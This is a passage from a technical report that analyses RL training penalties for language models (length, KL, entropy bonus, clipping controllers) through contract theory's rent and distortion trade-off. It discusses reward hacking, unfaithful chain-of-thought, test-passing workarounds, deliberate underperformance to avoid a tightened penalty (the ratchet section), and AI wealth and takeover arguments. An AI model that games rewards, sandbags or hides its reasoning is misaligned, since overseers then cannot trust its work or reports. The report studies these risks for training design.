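At about the same length, QGLAS kept nearly all of the improvement from training, while the other two kept between 68% and 76%. So the form of the penalty mattered a great deal here, unlike in the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues. The averages also hide a drop on the instruction-following test, where GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training on the quality reward alone, and to 39.0 with QGLAS. The reward model evidently gave too little weight to following exact instructions, and correcting for length cannot fix that.

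Better grading can also restrain length. In one of Xiaomi's coding experiments, a grader compared the solutions that passed the tests and shifted credit towards the more precise ones. Total length grew gradually with the grader and rapidly without it. The models trained without it also added unnecessary workarounds to improve their chances of passing.

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

A token price could make reasoning harder for people to follow, because it rewards any shorthand that uses fewer tokens. The mathematics models of Liu and colleagues mostly shortened their reasoning by taking fewer steps instead. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of steps fell from 461 to 118, while the average step shrank only from 34 tokens to 29. The largest reduction was in wrong answers, which went from 736 steps to 131 as the model stopped repeating itself.

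A designer can also reward readability directly. Microsoft AI's model began to mix foreign words into its English reasoning as responses got longer, so the company added a reward for staying in English. Each non-English word lowers the reward by 0.0025 points, up to a limit. With a maximum length of 8,000 tokens and a pass rate of 80%, the deduction for one word equals the length penalty for about 100 tokens, so the policy has little incentive to change language to save space.

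Readable reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they counted its reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. They trained two small models on mathematics with a penalty on long correct answers and also tested models from an earlier study. Faithfulness increased as responses became shorter.

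Shorter responses were often more faithful to begin with, which might explain part of the increase. But for the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, but it counted any mention of the hint, even when the model said it would ignore the hint. The newer definition seems better, although nobody has a convincing explanation for the result, and it may not hold for larger models.

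The same models also took more shortcuts. Before training, Qwen3-4B went through a long text word by word and counted the spelling mistakes correctly 94% of the time. After training with the length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. Prompting it to work step by step restored the word-by-word method.

In another test, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. It made the change correctly but often stopped before copying the rest of the code. When Feron and the co-author rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model returned the complete result as reliably as before. The training penalty had applied only to correct answers to mathematics problems, where stopping after the important part is harmless. An AI judge that read the model's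 reasoning could not predict when the model would leave code out.

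## The entropy bonus as a charge on certainty

An entropy bonus pays the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. On a single prompt, the policy's entropy is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

A policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero. A policy that picks evenly among *N* responses has the highest possible entropy, ln *N* nats, which is 0.69 for two responses and 2.30 for ten.

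The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with an unusual reference model. Let *u* be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the *N* responses a probability of 1/*N*. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\big(N\pi(y)\big)=\ln N-H(\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha H(\pi)=-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u)+\alpha\ln N$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding α to the reward for each nat of entropy therefore has the same effect as subtracting α for each nat of certainty. With ten possible responses, complete certainty reduces the reward by 2.30α.

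The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty carries over. The reference probabilities are all equal, so they cancel, leaving

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')/\alpha}}$$

Machine learning researchers call this the softmax rule, and economists call it the logit. The table applies it to two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| Entropy weight α | Share of the better response | Entropy in nats |
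|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.69 |

At α = 0.05, a policy that gives the worse response 12% of the time loses 0.012 points of reward but gains an entropy bonus of 0.018. If the rewards differed by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the policy would choose the better response 98% of the time. The strength of the incentive is again the ratio of the reward difference to the weight α.

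### Precision as effort

Economists have derived the same rule by assuming that being careful takes effort. *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) assumes that carrying out any intended choice takes effort, and subtracts the disutility of that effort from the payoff. A pharmacist, for example, can check each prescription once or five times, and will probably check more often when a mistake would be dangerous. One form of the disutility gives the logit. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) sets the charge for reducing mistakes equal to the reduction in entropy, which is the same charge that an entropy bonus imposes.

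A related theory, rational inattention, applies the cost to finding out which option is best. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* uses the example of a firm deciding how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. The firm's information cost is proportional to how much it expects its uncertainty to fall. Its choices then follow a logit with extra weights that favour candidates who looked promising before the interviews. If all the candidates looked alike beforehand, the weights cancel and the choices follow the ordinary logit.

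The weighted rule resembles a KL penalty, with the firm's first impressions in the place of the reference model, and the unweighted rule resembles an entropy bonus. (One difference is that the firm's weights change with the price of information, while the reference model stays fixed.)

A rationally inattentive firm ignores a duplicate option, but the ordinary logit counts it as a new one. The entropy bonus has the same flaw as the logit, because it treats every wording as a separate response. Suppose a correct answer has one possible wording and a wrong answer has 1,000, and the correct answer earns 0.5 points more. With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus gives the wrong answer 87% of the time.

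A pharmacist has to work to be precise, but a language model uses no more computing to pick its most probable token than to draw one at random, so the entropy bonus penalizes certainty that takes no extra effort. The designer might still want the penalty, but only for its effect on training.

### Random text as the free behaviour

If every response earns the same reward, a KL penalty returns the policy to the reference model, a length penalty makes it stop writing, and an entropy bonus makes it write random tokens. Microsoft AI's reasoning model would get the full entropy bonus only by picking each of the 200,019 tokens in its vocabulary equally often, which would produce useless text. The KL penalty is a much safer way to weaken an incentive because the reference model is usually worth returning to.

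Suppose a policy can answer honestly or cheat, and cheating earns 0.1 points more. Raising the entropy weight α from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the rate of cheating from 88% to 55%, but no entropy weight can bring it below 50%. A KL penalty can bring it close to zero if the reference model rarely cheats. So when a proxy reward is poor, the advice to weaken incentives supports raising the KL weight β much more than raising α.

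A designer can also use both terms. By the same derivation as before, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The bonus weakens the response to reward, but it also flattens the reference model's distribution. With β = 0.1 and no bonus, the optimal policy used the one-in-a-million hack in about 2% of responses. Adding α = 0.1 raises that to 13% if the reference model has only one ordinary response. With 1,000 equally likely ordinary responses, the rate falls to 0.5%, because the bonus also favors spreading probability across all of them. A designer who adds a bonus can therefore make a rare hack more or less common.

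### Adding up entropy over tokens

The size of the bonus depends on how the program combines the entropies of a response's many tokens. If it adds them up, even a tiny weight can matter. At α = 0.001, an extra 0.1 nats per token earns 1 point over 10,000 tokens, as much as a correct answer, and 2 points over 20,000. A thousand tokens of completely random text have an entropy of about 12,200 nats, which would earn 12.2 points.

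An entropy bonus summed over tokens also works against a length penalty. If each token has an entropy of 0.3 nats and α = 0.001, every additional token adds 0.0003 points. With a length penalty of 0.0001 points per token, the policy gains a net 0.0002 points for each extra token it writes.

Averaging over the tokens in a response removes most of this. An extra 0.1 nats per token then earns 0.0001 points at any response length, and completely random text earns only 0.012. *No Free Lunch* and *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both define policy entropy as this kind of average.

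A reward averaged over tokens can still affect response length, since the policy can change which tokens it writes. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite of an entropy bonus, rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for certainty instead of correctness. All four rewards were averaged over tokens, yet responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. Ordinary training on correct answers kept them at about 5,300. One of the certainty rewards briefly raised accuracy on programming problems to 16.6%, but none sustained its early gains.

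Many programs put the entropy term in the loss. The training code for Skywork-OR1, described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), divides both the reward term and the entropy term by the total number of tokens in the batch. The program then raises entropy at the positions the policy has already reached, without rewarding it for writing more. But dividing both terms by the same number keeps the balance between them at each token the same as with a summed bonus.

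Small losses can therefore accumulate. Suppose the policy chooses between two words, and the worse one lowers the expected reward by 0.001. At α = 0.001, the policy picks the worse word 27% of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, the expected loss is 0.27 points if the losses add up. This is the report's own calculation, and it may partly explain why real runs break down at weights that look negligible.

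### Paying for exploration

Developers add the entropy bonus mainly to keep the policy trying different approaches. If the policy uses a promising method in 1% of its responses, there is a 15% chance that at least one response in a GRPO group of 16 will use it. If the rate falls to 0.01%, the chance is 0.16%, and the method will probably disappear before training can reinforce it.

The closest result in contract theory comes from Gustavo Manso's 2011 model of innovation. Manso showed that a contract that motivates exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

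Suppose a worker does one task a month, and the usual method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. If the worker tries the new method in the first month and keeps it only if it works, the expected number of successes over two months is 1.1, compared with 1 for the usual method. But a worker paid only for the first month will prefer the usual method, because it is more likely to succeed that month. The worker gains from trying the new method only if an early success pays less than twice as much as a later one.

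A policy trained with GRPO resembles the worker paid for one month, because each update credits a response with its own score and ignores what the designer might learn from it. An entropy bonus partly corrects this. If the two methods succeed 40% and 50% of the time, their expected rewards differ by 0.1, and with the bonus weighted at α = 0.05, the policy still uses the weaker method in 12% of its responses.

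Manso's contract directs the worker better, however, because it pays for exploration through later success. The worker therefore has a reason to choose experiments that might succeed. The entropy bonus rewards random spelling mistakes as much as a new method of proof.

Changing how strongly training reacts to failures and successes comes closer to Manso's contract. PPO and GRPO clip both upward updates, for tokens from above-average responses, and downward updates, for tokens from below-average responses. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping the downward updates raises entropy and clipping the upward ones lowers it.

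Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a matching pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy fell less when they tightened the limit on downward updates from 20% to 12%, and more when they loosened it to 28%. They also found that above-average responses cause most of the fall in entropy, and proposed giving those responses less weight. Manso's contract likewise punishes failure less and pays less for early success, but the worker is looking ahead to a later reward and the policy isn't.

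### Who does the randomizing

Randomness also appears in contract theory as a defence against gaming. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued for keeping the content of civil service examinations secret, so that candidates would have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this idea with two tasks. The employer wants a balance between the tasks, but only the worker knows which one he finds easier. They prove that if pay for each task is proportional to measured performance, no menu of openly stated contracts can get both types of worker to work on both tasks.

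An opaque contract can get a worker to split effort between two tasks. The employer commits to a coin toss that decides which task will pay more, and the worker chooses how to divide the effort before learning the result. A worker who dislikes risk does some of each task as insurance. The employer has to compensate the worker for the added risk, so the scheme isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues show that an open contract does better if the worker has no private information or is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough.

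The result doesn't apply to a policy that maximizes expected reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a response is rewarded for its accuracy score or its clarity score. A response that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has the same expected reward as a response that scores 0.5 on both, so maximizing expected reward doesn't favor the balanced one. The designer can encourage balance more directly by rewarding the lower of the two scores. Ederer and colleagues rule out such formulas partly because people find complicated contracts hard to understand, which isn't a problem for a training program.

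With an entropy bonus, the designer announces a fixed reward and the policy randomizes its responses, whereas in the opaque contract the employer randomizes the payment and the worker makes a definite choice. Randomizing the responses doesn't hide which behaviour is rewarded, so it doesn't deter gaming.

The bonus may even make a hack more likely to appear during training. A run of 320,000 responses had about a 27% chance of containing the one-in-a-million hack. If extra randomness made the hack ten times as common, the chance would be 96%.

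### Does falling entropy limit performance?

Without intervention, entropy often collapses early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They fitted performance *R* on held-out problems to entropy *H* with

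$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Once entropy reaches zero, the formula allows no further improvement, and performance stops at *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 15% of training predicted final performance to within about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward. They say it happens because training usually reinforces responses the policy already prefers. If a policy uses one method 90% of the time and another 10%, its entropy is 0.33 nats. Raising the common method to 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare one to 20% increases it to 0.50. Entropy therefore falls when high-scoring responses tend to be the ones the policy already favours, which was the case throughout the run that Cui and colleagues tracked.

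The fitted curve doesn't show that better performance requires losing entropy, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off can fit a smooth curve even if neither limits the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested the connection by using an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and ended up more accurate than one trained without the bonus. Across their runs, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

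*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a case in which low entropy did little harm. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model it produced solved 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 77% for the best method tested. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other projects have seen different patterns, and they don't present their formula as universal. A sudden early collapse in entropy is still a useful warning, but entropy by itself is a poor target.

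Choosing a fixed entropy weight is difficult too. The table compares two experiments on models with 7 billion parameters.

| Entropy weight α | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Entropy collapsed |
| 0.0005 | Not tested | Entropy exploded |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Entropy exploded |
| 0.005 | Stable entropy, no gain in accuracy | Entropy exploded |
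| 0.01 | Entropy exploded | Entropy exploded |

In a separate test, He and colleagues kept α at 0.001 and changed only the set of mathematics problems. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. The researchers suspect that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, raises the probability of many unwanted tokens.

Cui and colleagues had more success by penalizing large changes only to the tiny fraction of tokens that accounted for most of the pressure towards certainty. Average accuracy across seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, also recommends controlling such tokens rather than using a general bonus, but warns that this doesn't prevent every collapse.

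An entropy bonus may also improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO made a model more confident in both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between them. A positive entropy weight reduced this overconfidence, and a negative one made it worse.

### Controllers that aim for a level of entropy

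Because a fixed weight is hard to choose, He and colleagues let the program adjust it. They set a target entropy of 0.2 nats per token. After each step, the program raises a stored weight by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and lowers it by 0.005 if entropy is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. In a run that had otherwise collapsed, this kept entropy up and improved test scores. Entropy was still unstable when the program made four updates per batch, so the researchers advise against the method in that setting.

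This is still a charge on certainty, but the controller now sets its rate, α, instead of the designer. In the example with two responses, an entropy of 0.2 nats means choosing the better one about 95% of the time. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the controller settles at an α of about 0.034. If the designer doubles the difference, the controller doubles α and the policy behaves as before. It is as if a worker's dislike of careful work grew in proportion to the pay for it. The designer can no longer strengthen the incentive by raising the reward, and has to lower the entropy target instead.

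Microsoft AI's controller adjusts the clipping limit rather than the reward. The limit initially lets a token from an above-average response reach 2.5 times its old probability before the updates stop. When entropy falls below a target of 0.3 nats per token, the controller raises the limit, to at most 5 times the old probability, so rare tokens in good responses can gain probability faster. It lowers the limit when entropy is above the target. Microsoft AI found that an explicit entropy bonus performed worse than this controller.

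That finding is consistent with the trouble other teams had with fixed bonuses, but it doesn't show that a wider limit is always better. When Cui and colleagues used a fixed wider limit, accuracy rose at first and later fell. An adjustable limit might avoid that decline because it can tighten again when entropy rises too far.

Microsoft AI's controller adjusts a clipping limit, so unlike the KL penalty, the length penalty and the entropy bonus, it isn't an incentive cost. If every response earned the same reward, an entropy bonus would push the policy towards random text. The controller would do nothing, because a wider limit only lets through changes produced by differences in reward, and here rewards wouldn't differ. Like any clipping limit, it also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a policy that always gives a single correct answer isn't penalised for being certain.

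The controller also depends on the update schedule. With one update per fresh batch, the new and old probabilities are equal when the program computes the update, so the clipping limit has no effect at any setting. Microsoft AI makes five updates before refreshing the model that generates responses, so the probabilities can differ and the limit can take effect. An entropy bonus changes the objective under either schedule.

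## Rent and distortion when reward costs nothing to pay

The employer in the salesperson example accepted ordinary work because a commission high enough to induce hard work would have given away too much of the sales. Whether a designer ever has the same reason to accept less depends on where rent comes from. The two standard explanations in economics are that the worker can't pay money back after a bad result, or that the worker knows something the employer doesn't.

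### A worker with no savings

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, analyse a worker whose effort, *e*, is the probability of success. Suppose that effort costs the worker ½*e*², and that success is worth 1 to the employer and failure nothing. The joint surplus, *e* − ½*e*², is highest at *e* = 1, where it equals 0.5.

The employer sees only whether the worker succeeded. The worker has no savings, so pay can't fall below zero, and the best contract pays a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. The worker raises effort *e* until its marginal cost, which is also *e*, equals the bonus. Effort therefore equals *b*, and the employer keeps *b*(1 − *b*) on average.

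| Bonus | Effort | Employer's profit | Worker's rent | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The employer offers a bonus of 0.5. The worker earns a rent of 0.125, and the joint surplus is 0.125 below its maximum. A higher bonus would produce more successes, but the employer would also have to pay it on the successes the worker was already going to deliver. Laffont and Martimort's general condition is that the value of a little more effort should equal its cost to the worker plus the increase in rent. Here the value is 1 per unit of effort, and the cost and the increase in rent are each *e*, so 1 = 2*e*.

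The worker earns a rent because they have no savings. If they had savings of 0.125, the employer could take all of it as a fee for the job, which would eliminate the rent and leave effort at 0.5. With savings of 0.32, the employer would charge all of it and raise the bonus to 0.8. With savings of 0.5, the worker could buy the job, keep the full value of every success and work at full effort. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, likewise attribute the lost surplus to the fact that an agent with limited liability can't buy the project.

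### A firm that knows its own costs

The other kind of rent appears in a model of regulation that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out a simplified version. A regulator buys a project from a firm. Its final cost is the firm's intrinsic cost minus whatever the manager saves through effort. The regulator sees the final cost but not the two parts, so a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one by making less effort.

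Suppose the firm's intrinsic cost is either 10 or 10.5 million dollars, with equal probability, and that saving *e* million takes effort equivalent to a loss of ½*e*² million for the manager. The efficient saving is then 1 million in either case. The regulator reimburses the final cost, adds a fee, and lets the firm choose from a menu of two contracts. The table compares two such menus, in millions of dollars.

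| | Both firms save 1 | High-cost firm saves only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm's final cost and fee | 9.5 and 0.5 | 10 and 0.125 |
| Low-cost firm's final cost and fee | 9 and 0.875 | 9 and 0.625 |
| Low-cost firm's rent | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Regulator's average spending | 9.94 | 9.88 |

Under the first menu, a low-cost firm that took the high-cost firm's contract would reach a final cost of 9.5 by saving only 0.5. That effort costs 0.125, so the firm would keep 0.375 of the fee. To prevent this, the regulator has to leave the low-cost firm at least 0.375 in its own contract. Asking the high-cost firm to save less lowers its fee and makes its contract less attractive to the low-cost firm. The regulator loses 0.125 of efficiency when the firm turns out to be high-cost, but saves 0.25 of rent when it turns out to be low-cost. The low-cost firm's incentives are not weakened, so it still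 makes the full saving.

This kind of rent has a lot in common with the first. Laffont and Martimort point out that in both cases the principal asks for less in order to reduce the agent's rent. Poblete and Spulber derive a ratio that describes both the best contract for hidden effort and the rents in a corresponding model of hidden information.

The example treats every dollar of rent as a loss. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator also values the firm's welfare, so a dollar of rent is mostly a transfer, and society loses only the extra cost of raising that dollar through taxes. The high-cost firm in the example should save about 0.88 million if that extra cost is 30 cents, and the full 1 million if it is zero.

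Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat described that last case in 1979. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a regulator can get efficient production by giving the firm the entire social surplus, provided the regulator can raise money without doing harm and values the firm's profit as much as consumers' gains. Real governments can't do this because public money is scarce and voters care who gets it, but neither constraint applies to a designer handing out reward.

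### The same job with free reward

This report's own comparison replaces the worker with a policy. It assumes that the training objective adds *b* for success and subtracts ½*e*² for a success probability of *e*, and that training reaches the optimum. The policy then responds exactly as the worker did, so a bonus of 0.5 again produces a success probability of 0.5. But the designer doesn't give up *b* when the policy succeeds.

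If the charge corresponds to no real cost, the designer's gain is *e*, and any bonus of at least 1 is best. If the charge reflects a real cost, such as computing, the designer's gain is *e* − ½*e*², and the best bonus is exactly 1. In both cases, the employer's reason for offering 0.5 no longer applies.

A designer might still choose a bonus of 0.5 for another reason. If the true cost of success is *e*², twice what the objective charges, the best success probability is 0.5. A bonus of 0.5 achieves this, as does keeping the bonus at 1 and doubling the charge. The incentive is as weak as the employer's, but its purpose is to correct a charge that was too low, not to reduce rent. A designer who weakens incentives because the proxy reward is poor or drift is harmful is also protecting the true objective.

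The participation constraint disappears too. An employer has to compensate a worker for effort because the worker can leave. The designer doesn't have to compensate the policy for its KL penalty, and could even subtract 100 points from the reward for every response without changing the best policy, since a constant cancels out of the formula for π\*. The designer can therefore always impose the equivalent of an entry fee, which an employer could charge only a worker with savings. GRPO removes the constant anyway when it subtracts the group's average.

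The designer still has to satisfy the incentive constraint, which requires the desired behaviour to score better than the alternatives after all penalties are subtracted. Like an employer, the designer has to create this difference in reward, but can do so by lowering the reward for the alternatives, and no budget limits the size of the difference.

### What the policy appears to keep

The policy ends up with something that looks like rent. At the optimal policy π\*, the KL-penalized objective equals β·log E_π₀[exp(*r*/β)]. A policy that stayed at the reference model π₀ would get only the reference model's average reward. The difference, β·KL(π₀‖π\*), is never negative.

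For the rare hack at β = 0.05, that difference was 0.309, which is reward beyond what would offset the penalty, just as the worker's 0.125 is pay beyond what would offset the effort. Raising the bonus slightly increases the worker's rent at a rate equal to the probability of success. Similarly, scaling up the reward slightly increases the policy's optimal value at a rate equal to its average reward.

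The designer loses nothing when the policy earns this apparent rent. Subtracting 0.309 points from the reward for every response would reduce the rent to zero, but the policy would still hack 99.8% of the time and the designer would be no better off. By contrast, an employer who could take 0.125 from the worker would be 0.125 richer.

Even if the policy's payoff mattered for its own sake, the trade-off between rent and distortion would not return. Laffont and Martimort note that a principal who gives the agent's payoff the same weight as its own cares only about total surplus and has no reason to reduce rent.

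### Hidden difficulty

Tokens are a better place to look for the trade-off between rent and distortion, because they cost money and the designer doesn't know exactly how many each problem needs. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) introduced the pass-rate scaling that Microsoft AI later adopted for its length penalty. The paper's multiplier, unlike Microsoft AI's, never falls below one over the number of sampled answers, so even a problem that the policy always fails carries a small length penalty.

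Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way for 100 steps cut its token use by about half without a significant loss of accuracy. The original model used 2.4 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, and training raised that ratio to 5.35. A version of the model that other researchers had trained to write answers of a requested length had a ratio of about 1.

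The penalty gives the policy a strong incentive to keep attempts short on easy problems and a weak one on hard problems, much as a regulator's menu gives a low-cost firm a stronger incentive to save than a high-cost firm. The regulator weakens the high-cost firm's incentive only because it can't tell the firms apart and has to discourage the low-cost firm from imitating the high-cost one. If it could tell them apart, it would ask both for the full saving. The policy doesn't choose from a menu. Pass-rate scaling instead depends on the program's estimate of how hard each problem is, and it lowers the penalty on hard problems to encourage long attempts.

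Hidden difficulty creates rent when the reward is money. In this original example, a company hires a contractor who pays for the tokens and can tell how hard each problem is. Half the problems have difficulty τ = 500 and half have τ = 4,000, with τ defined as in the earlier success curve. A token costs 0.0001, and a correct answer is worth 1. The company can pay only for correct answers, and it must pay the same price for each. The other column shows a designer who trains a policy on the same problems with a reward of 1 and charges it the true cost of tokens.

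| | Company and contractor | Designer and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a correct answer | 0.22 | 1 |
| Easy problems | 749 tokens, 78% correct | 1,498 tokens, 95% correct |
| Hard problems | Not attempted | 3,665 tokens, 60% correct |
| Company's or designer's gain per problem | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Contractor's rent per problem | 0.05 | – |

The company gives up on the hard problems. The contractor won't attempt them for less than 0.40, and the company would then have to pay that much for the easy ones too. Its best price above 0.40 is 0.47, which would gain it only 0.28. Laffont and Martimort call this a shut-down policy, in which the principal stops dealing with the high-cost type to avoid overpaying the low-cost one.

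The designer has the same incomplete information as the company but gets the full surplus. Letting a contractor keep as much as the policy scores after the token charge would lose the company a lot of money, whereas the designer loses nothing by giving out points. This is Loeb and Magat's solution, and it needs no menu. It assumes that the policy can judge how difficult a problem is. A policy that can't will waste tokens on some problems and give up too soon on others, but because it lacks information rather than because it withholds it.

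### Holding back to keep the charge low

A penalty that rises with success could also produce the ratchet effect by giving the policy an incentive to fail. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory to avoid looking too productive.

Laffont and Tirole extend the regulation problem to two periods. The regulator can't promise to ignore in the second period what it learned in the first, so a firm that reveals its true cost will earn no rent later. A firm that pretends its cost is slightly higher loses almost nothing now, because a small departure from its best choice barely lowers its payoff, but it gains an appreciable rent in the second period. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period contract can therefore get every type of firm to reveal itself. The problem arises only if the firm cares about the future and the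 regulator can't commit. A regulator that can commit avoids it by offering the same contract in both periods.

To see whether training with Microsoft AI's penalty rewards holding back, take a group of *K* answers and change one of them from wrong to right. This derivation is original. The answer gains 1 point for being correct, but the pass rate rises by 1/*K*, which raises the charge on every answer in the group. Relative to the group's average score, the answer gains

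$$1-\frac{1}{K}-\frac{w\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{K}$$

where *w* is the penalty's weight of 0.25, ℓᵢ is the answer's own length and the barred ℓ is the group's average length, both as fractions of the maximum. The last term is the only incentive to hold back. With 128 answers it is never more than 0.002 points, and for an answer of average length it is exactly zero, because the charge on that answer rises by the same amount as the average charge. For shorter answers it becomes a tiny incentive to succeed. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which can't change the sign.

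The incentive would be different for a worker who collected the total for all 128 answers. If answers average half the maximum length, one more success would raise the group's total penalty by 0.125 points. That would cancel an eighth of the reward for succeeding, which is noticeable but far too little to make failure the better choice.

Microsoft AI's filter on problems gives the policy no incentive to hold back, though it would give one to a contractor who earned money on each problem kept in training. The program discards a problem when more than 80% of the answers are correct, so 102 correct answers out of 128 keep it in training and 103 remove it. Suppose 102 of the other 127 answers are correct. If the last answer is also correct, the program discards the group and makes no update. If it is wrong, the group stays and the update makes that wrong answer less likely, which is worse for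 the policy than no update.

The same reasoning applies across training steps. The program measures the pass rate afresh at each step, and no update accounts for how success at that step will affect later penalties. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the policy behaves like a firm that puts no weight on the second period.

A ratchet could return if both periods fell within a single episode. Suppose an agent does two tasks in a row. Solving the first earns 0.1 points but causes the program to tighten the token limit on the second, which cuts the chance of earning 1 point there from 80% to 60%. The agent then expects 0.7 points in total if it solves the first task and 0.8 if it fails, so training on the total would teach it to fail the first task. The designer can avoid this by fixing the limits in advance, a commitment that Laffont and Tirole's regulator cannot make. A model that could foresee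 its later training might also hold back deliberately, but the update would discourage this whenever some of its answers succeeded.

### Rent as a measure of AI risk

The contractor example shows that rent depends on who pays, not on whether the agent is a person or a program. Ivanov and colleagues study AI agents that belong to different owners. They object that the usual practice of adjusting an agent's rewards assumes control over its training and ignores what the adjustments cost. In their model, the principal pays the agent out of its own reward, and payments can't be negative.

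The last round of their smallest example shows the trade-off between rent and distortion. The agent can take a free action, which leads to a good outcome 10% of the time, or one that costs 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time. To make the costly action worthwhile, the principal has to pay 1 for each good outcome, which leaves the agent a rent of 0.1. In the original example, a good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal, so the principal does better by paying. If it were worth only 1.1, the principal would get 0.09 by paying and 0.11 by not paying, and so would settle for the free action, even though the costly one produces a joint surplus of 0.19.

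Rent also comes up in arguments about how dangerous advanced AI could be. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was essentially an agency problem, and that it implied far larger rents than economists usually find. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. In his view, AI systems could grow rich from them while people also became better off. The harm would come later, if the systems used their wealth for influence or in a conflict with humans.

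Both positions assume that AI systems can keep what they earn. Money and computing time can accumulate, but points in a training objective can't, so a policy has none to spend after deployment. If AI agents come to hold money or lease their own computers, the economics of rent will apply to them fairly directly, and competition between agents might keep the rents small. Training rewards provide no evidence about how large those rents would be.

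Rent is a poor measure even of what goes wrong in training. At β = 0.05, a policy that learns to answer correctly, starting from a reference model that is right half the time, gains 0.47 points after the KL penalty. The policy that learned the rare hack gained only 0.31, so the useful policy has the larger rent. Rent also doesn't depend on how much harm a hack does, so the hack's rent would still be 0.31 if it deleted a customer's files.

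The economist Daniel Garrett pointed out that economists can easily write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realizing that the agent can reach it through a disastrous action. They rarely study such models because the conclusion is obvious. Most published models, like the salesperson's table, assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so small rents in them don't show that disasters are unlikely.

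For a designer training its own model, distortion is therefore the part of the trade-off worth measuring. Accepting distortion to reduce rent makes sense only when someone has to pay the reward. The policy can still use too few tokens or drift too far when a penalty differs from the real cost or the proxy reward is wrong, and the designer bears the full loss.
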